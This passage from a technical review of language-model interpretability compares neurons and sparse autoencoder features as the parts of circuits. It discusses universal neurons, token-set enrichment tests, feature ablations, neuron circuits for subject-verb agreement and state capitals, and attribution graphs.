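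To find where negation is processed, they restricted attention in a few layers at a time. Accuracy dropped sharply when they did this around layer 14, so attention there matters for getting the answer right. They then applied the logit lens to the attention outputs of layers 10 to 18 and asked another language model to look for relevant words among the ten most promoted and ten most suppressed tokens in each layer. In more than 80% of the examples, at least one layer promoted a word related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". In more than 30%, at least one layer suppressed words for the excluded concept, such as "Europeans" when the answer must not be in Europe.

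Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both mechanisms but rely more on construction. The two percentages are not entirely comparable, though, because many more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia", which makes a match easier to find among the promoted tokens. Running the same search on tokens from unrelated prompts would show how much of each percentage is due to chance.

For the feed-forward layers, the researchers used sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. They inspected about 50 features for each of 20 prompts, and for eight of the prompts they found features that promoted suitable answers. One promoted "Windows" after a request for operating systems that are not open source. The researchers could not make sense of most of the tokens these features suppressed. This evidence comes from the features' estimated contributions to the answer, not from switching the features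 off.

The study therefore traces promotion and suppression to particular attention layers, and some of the promotion to learned features, but it doesn't test whether suppression neurons help exclude the negated concept. An investigator could test this by selecting late neurons that suppress amphibians, ablating them on the negated prompts, and comparing the probabilities of "frog" and "dog" separately with those of unrelated words. If the neurons contribute to the suppression, "frog" should become more likely relative to those words, while "dog" should barely change. Restricting attention around layer 14 should also make the neurons less active.

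## Neurons and learned features as the parts of a circuit

Researchers disagree about whether circuits should be built from single neurons. The usual objection is that many neurons fire in several unrelated contexts, so knowing that a neuron was active isn't enough to tell what it contributed. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the common explanation that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. According to *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024), an interpretable concept typically combines so many neurons that a circuit traced through them becomes too large to study.

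### Neurons that recur across training runs

Gurnee and colleagues expected neurons with a single clear meaning to reappear when the same model is trained from a different random start. They recorded the activations of every neuron in five GPT-2 medium models on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in the first model, they found the neuron with the most strongly correlated activations in each of the other four.

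The best of 98,304 correlations can be fairly high by luck, so they needed a baseline. They replaced the neurons of each layer in the other models with random mixtures of that layer's neurons, then searched for the best match again. If single neurons were no more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures, both searches would do equally well. A neuron's score is the difference between the two, averaged over the other models:

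$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\Big)$$

Here $M$ is the set of other models, $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a random mixture. The researchers called a neuron universal if its score was above 0.5, though they don't claim a principled basis for this cutoff. About 1.3% of neurons in GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M were universal, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 Small.

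Universal neurons tend to have large weights and are usually inactive but occasionally very active. Almost all of those in the later layers are prediction, suppression or partition neurons, likely because every training run uses the same vocabulary. Models from different runs can represent an intermediate concept differently, but they all have to process and predict the same tokens, and groups such as years or tokens with a leading space are useful in any run.

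Gurnee and colleagues treat the low percentages as further evidence that neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of a network's behaviour. But a neuron can fail the test for different reasons. Suppose that year neurons fire rarely and always with the same strength:

| First run | Second run | Best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron for all years | One neuron for all years | 1.00 |
| One neuron for all years | Two neurons, each firing before half of them | 0.71 |
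| One neuron for all years | Three neurons, each firing before a third | 0.58 |
| A neuron for years and something unrelated | A neuron for years and something else unrelated | 0.50 |

With a baseline of 0.2, the last two neurons fail. Only the last one has mixed meanings. The one above it has a single clear meaning but fails because the second run divided the same work differently. A circuit also describes one trained model, and its parts can be real and useful in that model even if no other run has them.

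### Learned features and their token sets

The main alternative to neurons is the sparse autoencoder features mentioned in earlier sections. From a model's activations $x$, such as the residual stream at one layer, the autoencoder computes a list of numbers $z$ and uses it to reconstruct $x$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training makes $\hat x$ close to $x$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. Like a neuron, a feature has one vector that determines when it fires and another that it adds when it fires. Multiplying the second vector by the unembedding matrix gives the feature's effect on the logits. There can be many more features than entries in the stream, so in principle each feature can have a narrower meaning than a neuron. But the reconstruction is imperfect,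 so the features don't capture all of $x$.

*Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (2024) applied the statistics used for neurons to features from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Most features had roughly normally distributed effects on the logits, with a few outlier tokens that were often related words. Other features resembled the three kinds of neuron. Partition features separated tokens by leading space and capital letter, and prediction features promoted sets such as digits or verbs in one form.

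Features and neurons match less closely for suppression. Suppression neurons have high kurtosis, but the post's suppression features have negative skew and low kurtosis. These features may just be lopsided partition features, and the boundary between the two classes is unclear, according to the post. The post also gives no counts, so it doesn't show whether these shapes are more common among features than among neurons.

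### The token-set enrichment test

The post also tests whether a feature favours a named set of tokens, using a method that biologists developed for sets of genes. It has four steps:

1. Make a library of token sets. The post used spelling rules, a program that tags parts of speech, and lists of common first names.
2. Rank the vocabulary by the feature's logit effect and compute a running sum down the list. The sum rises at each token in the set and falls at each token outside it.
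3. Plot the resulting scores for all features and look for outliers.
4. For each outlier, plot the logit effects of tokens inside and outside the set separately.

In the simplest version of the second step, all rises are equal, all falls are equal, and the sum ends at zero. The score is the furthest the sum gets from zero. This invented example has eight tokens, four of which the tagging program has labelled as "-ing" verbs:

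| Token | Logit effect | In the set | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| " having" | 1.1 | yes | 0.25 |
| " including" | 0.9 | yes | 0.50 |
| " taking" | 0.8 | yes | 0.75 |
| " has" | 0.2 | no | 0.50 |
| " dog" | 0.1 | no | 0.25 |
| " Viking" | 0.0 | yes | 0.50 |
| " the" | −0.1 | no | 0.25 |
| "(" | −0.2 | no | 0 |

The score is 0.75. Without the mislabelled " Viking", it would be 1, the maximum. If the feature suppressed the set, the sum would fall first and the score would be negative, so this test distinguishes promotion from suppression, which the variance-reduction score doesn't. The simplest version uses only the order of the tokens, so making every logit effect a thousand times smaller wouldn't change the score. This is one reason the fourth step matters.

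A full version would also shuffle the set labels many times to measure how high a score can get by chance. The post omits this step and sets no cutoff. Even at a false-positive rate of 1%, testing 5,000 features against five sets would produce about 250 false hits.

The strongest result was a feature for "-ing" verbs. It promoted all but a few tokens in the set, and those few included " Viking" and "String", which the tagging program had mislabelled. For another feature, the top of the token list suggested two-letter words in capitals, but the test pointed to capitalised words of any length, and the feature's activations supported this broader label.

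The test can also suggest the wrong name for a feature. One feature scored highly for both past-tense verbs and past participles because the two sets share many words. Another seemed to promote boys' names, but its top tokens also included "Mr", its most suppressed tokens were strongly associated with women, and it often fired on punctuation after "he" or "his". The case studies cover only the 5,000 features with the highest skew, so they provide little evidence about suppression. They also rely on direct effects, without any ablations, even though several layers follow the one studied.

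### Ablating features that act on tokens

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) reports such ablations on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Liu and Deng used the weights to select features whose ten most promoted tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and whose logit effect was concentrated on few tokens. These criteria favour features that promote variants of one word, such as "Trust" and "mistrust". A feature for drinks could fail because "coffee" and "tea" are not spelled alike.

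On average, about a quarter of the features in each layer passed in the Gemma models and a fifth in Llama. These shares depend on the cutoffs, and varying the cutoffs in Gemma-2-9B gave shares from 10% to 50%. The pattern across layers varied much less. In Llama, almost no features passed in the early layers, but more than half did in the last layer. Liu and Deng compared the vectors that activate features with the model's token vectors and found that many early features instead matched particular *input* tokens. In Gemma, which uses the same vectors for input and output, the share that passed was high at both ends of the network and lower in the middle.

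For the ablations, they chose 100 passing features per layer and ran the model on the text that most activated each one. They removed the feature's contribution and measured how much the logit of the feature's top token changed. They repeated this with a comparison feature that fired at the same position, failed all three criteria and had an output vector of nearly the same length. The table shows the median change in the logit, ignoring its sign, for six of the 16 layers tested.

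| Model and layer | Passing features | Comparison features | Pairs in which the passing feature had more effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 5 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 40 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | 3.74 | 0.10 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 30 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 88% |

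This is good evidence that the logit effect identifies a token the feature influences. A change of 7.13 multiplies a token's odds by more than 1,000 if the other logits stay the same. The contrast with the comparison features is less informative. Liu and Deng measured both features on the passing feature's top token, and there was no particular reason to expect the comparison feature to affect that token. They also matched the length of the output vectors but not the activations. Each passing feature was at its peak activation, while the comparison feature only had to be active, so ablating the passing feature may have removed a much larger vector.

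The test also covers one token per feature, not a set, and ignoring the sign means that it can't separate promotion from suppression.

Features can matter in a circuit without promoting or suppressing a set of tokens. Liu and Deng found some that mainly change where the next layer's attention heads attend, and confirmed this by ablation. Some neurons do this too. Gurnee and colleagues found one in layer 4 of GPT-2 medium that makes a head in the next layer attend more to the start of the text, which largely switches the head off. A circuit that included only prediction and suppression neurons would leave out these features and neurons.

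### Circuits built from neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that researchers dismissed neurons too early. They looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. For example, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "is" to "are" after "The parent".

Patching each of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons separately would be slow, so they estimated the effects from gradients. A gradient measures how much the output changes per unit of change in an activation. If a neuron's activation is 3 after "The parents" and 1 after "The parent", and the gradient of the logit difference between "are" and "is" is 0.2, the neuron's estimated effect, called its attribution, is $(3-1)\times 0.2 = 0.4$.

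Gradients describe the effect of small changes, so they can mislead when the activation changes a lot. A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the two activations, which here took ten backward passes through the model. Arora and colleagues got better results from one pass with a method called RelP, which treats the attention patterns, the normalisation scales and the curved part of each neuron's activation function as constant multipliers, fixed at their values for the current text.

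A gated neuron multiplies two readings, so multiplying each reading by its gradient and adding the results counts the contribution twice. If the readings are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but the attributions add up to $3\times4 + 4\times3 = 24$. RelP therefore also halves the gradient at each such product, which keeps the total attribution the same from layer to layer.

The researchers ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs. They used the same faithfulness formula as in the arithmetic study, but with the logit difference between the two verb forms. Unlike the arithmetic measure, this difference doesn't change when every logit rises by the same amount. They also ablated the circuit to check whether the rest of the model could still do the task. For example, if the logit difference in favor of the correct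 verb is 4 in the full model and 0 in the fully ablated model, a circuit that reaches 3.8 on its own scores 0.95. If ablating the circuit leaves a difference of 0.2, the remaining components score 0.05.

About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests. This figure counts a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, so the number of different neurons is probably lower. In sentences like "The secretaries near the cars have", neurons in the middle layers tracked whether the subject was plural, and neurons in the late layers at "cars" mostly reflected the form of the upcoming verb.

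Some of the late neurons may be prediction neurons, but the study didn't classify them by their logit effects. The task would also miss many prediction neurons. A neuron that promotes "is" and "are" equally doesn't change the difference between them, so its attribution is zero even if it helps the model predict a verb.

A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. When the researchers traced connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reduces the number of connections by training models with most weights set to zero. The resulting circuits often contain neurons with clear meanings, but making the weights sparser also makes the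 models less capable.

### Neurons that promote capitals

Arora and colleagues then studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this example, they found 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. One group responded to Texas, another promoted capital cities in general, and a third promoted "Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's answer for five of the six groups. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state.

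Varying the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 between zero and twice its normal value switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. This suggests that the neuron is a prediction neuron for capitals, though the experiment doesn't show whether it promotes all capitals or suppresses states.

The method for finding these neurons could miss neurons that favor one candidate over another, because it measured each neuron's effect on the sum of the five highest logits. A neuron that adds 1 to the logit for "Austin" and subtracts 1 from the logit for "Texas" leaves this sum unchanged, although it multiplies the odds of "Austin" over "Texas" by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A neuron that raises all five logits equally increases the sum without changing the candidates' relative probabilities. As written, the selection rule also drops any neuron with a negative total,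 which would exclude neurons that suppress the leading candidates.

*ADAG*, a follow-up by the same team, groups the neurons automatically. For each prompt, it compares two neurons by the input tokens that drive them and by the output logits they change. It sets negative similarities to zero, then scores the pair by the harmonic mean of the input and output similarities. Two neurons with opposed outputs score zero however similar their inputs are, so a neuron that promotes an answer is rarely grouped with one that suppresses it. With 64 groups, almost no pairs within a group had entirely opposed effects, compared with 10% to 23% of pairs under standard clustering methods.

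The follow-up gives another reason not to rely on the logit effect of a neuron in an early layer. In layer 0 of Llama, the neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position in the text more than half the time, so its influence had to reach the current position through attention.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues trace circuits through learned features instead. They train a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce what the feed-forward layers add to the stream rather than the stream itself. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can add to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they replace the feed-forward layers with these features, hold the attention patterns and normalisation scales fixed, and add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The resulting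 model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

An attribution graph shows how the features in this replacement affect each other. The strength of a connection is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between the two features. The total input to a feature is the sum of the strengths of its incoming connections.

Near the output, the graphs contain features that promote particular tokens. When an 18-layer model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", features for the separate words activated features for single letters, which fed into one that promoted "DAG". For a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays, one path promoted sports in general, while another promoted "basketball" and suppressed "football". The two paths combine much like the overlapping number sets in the last section, except that one also suppresses a token.

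Suppressing these groups of features mostly changed the output as the graphs predicted. But the replacement model can work differently from the original model even when their outputs match. One layer after a change to the residual stream, the resulting changes in the two models still pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over the following layers. An attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis about the circuit that still has to be tested by intervening on the original model.

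### Which comparisons are like for like

The agreement experiment offers the fairest comparison of neurons and features, because Arora and colleagues tested both in the same model, on the same sentences and with the same ablations. Neurons needed somewhat larger circuits than features from the feed-forward layers when the researchers used integrated gradients, but RelP closed the gap. The comparison favoured features in one respect, because each autoencoder's reconstruction error counted as a single part of the circuit, although it can contain everything the features missed. On four simple sentence types, circuits of neurons were therefore about as small as circuits of features. The experiment did not compare how easy the parts were to understand.

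It also showed that earlier studies had used an unfair baseline by comparing features with the individual entries of a feed-forward layer's *output* vector, each of which mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer. Circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from these entries. The same was true in Gemma-2-2B.

In Anthropic's comparison of neurons with its learned features, Ameisen and colleagues set all neuron activations below a threshold to zero. The remaining neurons reproduced the model's predictions less well than the features did, which shows that the strongly active neurons are not enough by themselves. Arora and colleagues object that the comparison omits the simplest alternative, which is to keep every neuron and trace the circuit through the original model, leaving no reconstruction error.

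For state capitals, Arora and colleagues used neurons in Llama and found steps similar to those Anthropic researchers had found using features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This suggests that both methods can find the same kind of reasoning. But the models were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison either, and it can't show which method needs fewer parts or describes them more accurately.

Researchers could now compare neurons and features more closely in GPT-2. Hanna and colleagues identified the most important neurons in layer 10 for the "greater than" task, and Goodfire has since studied the same task with attribution graphs, according to Neuronpedia. If both methods used the same prompts and ablations, researchers could test how well ten neurons and ten features predict which years the model promotes.
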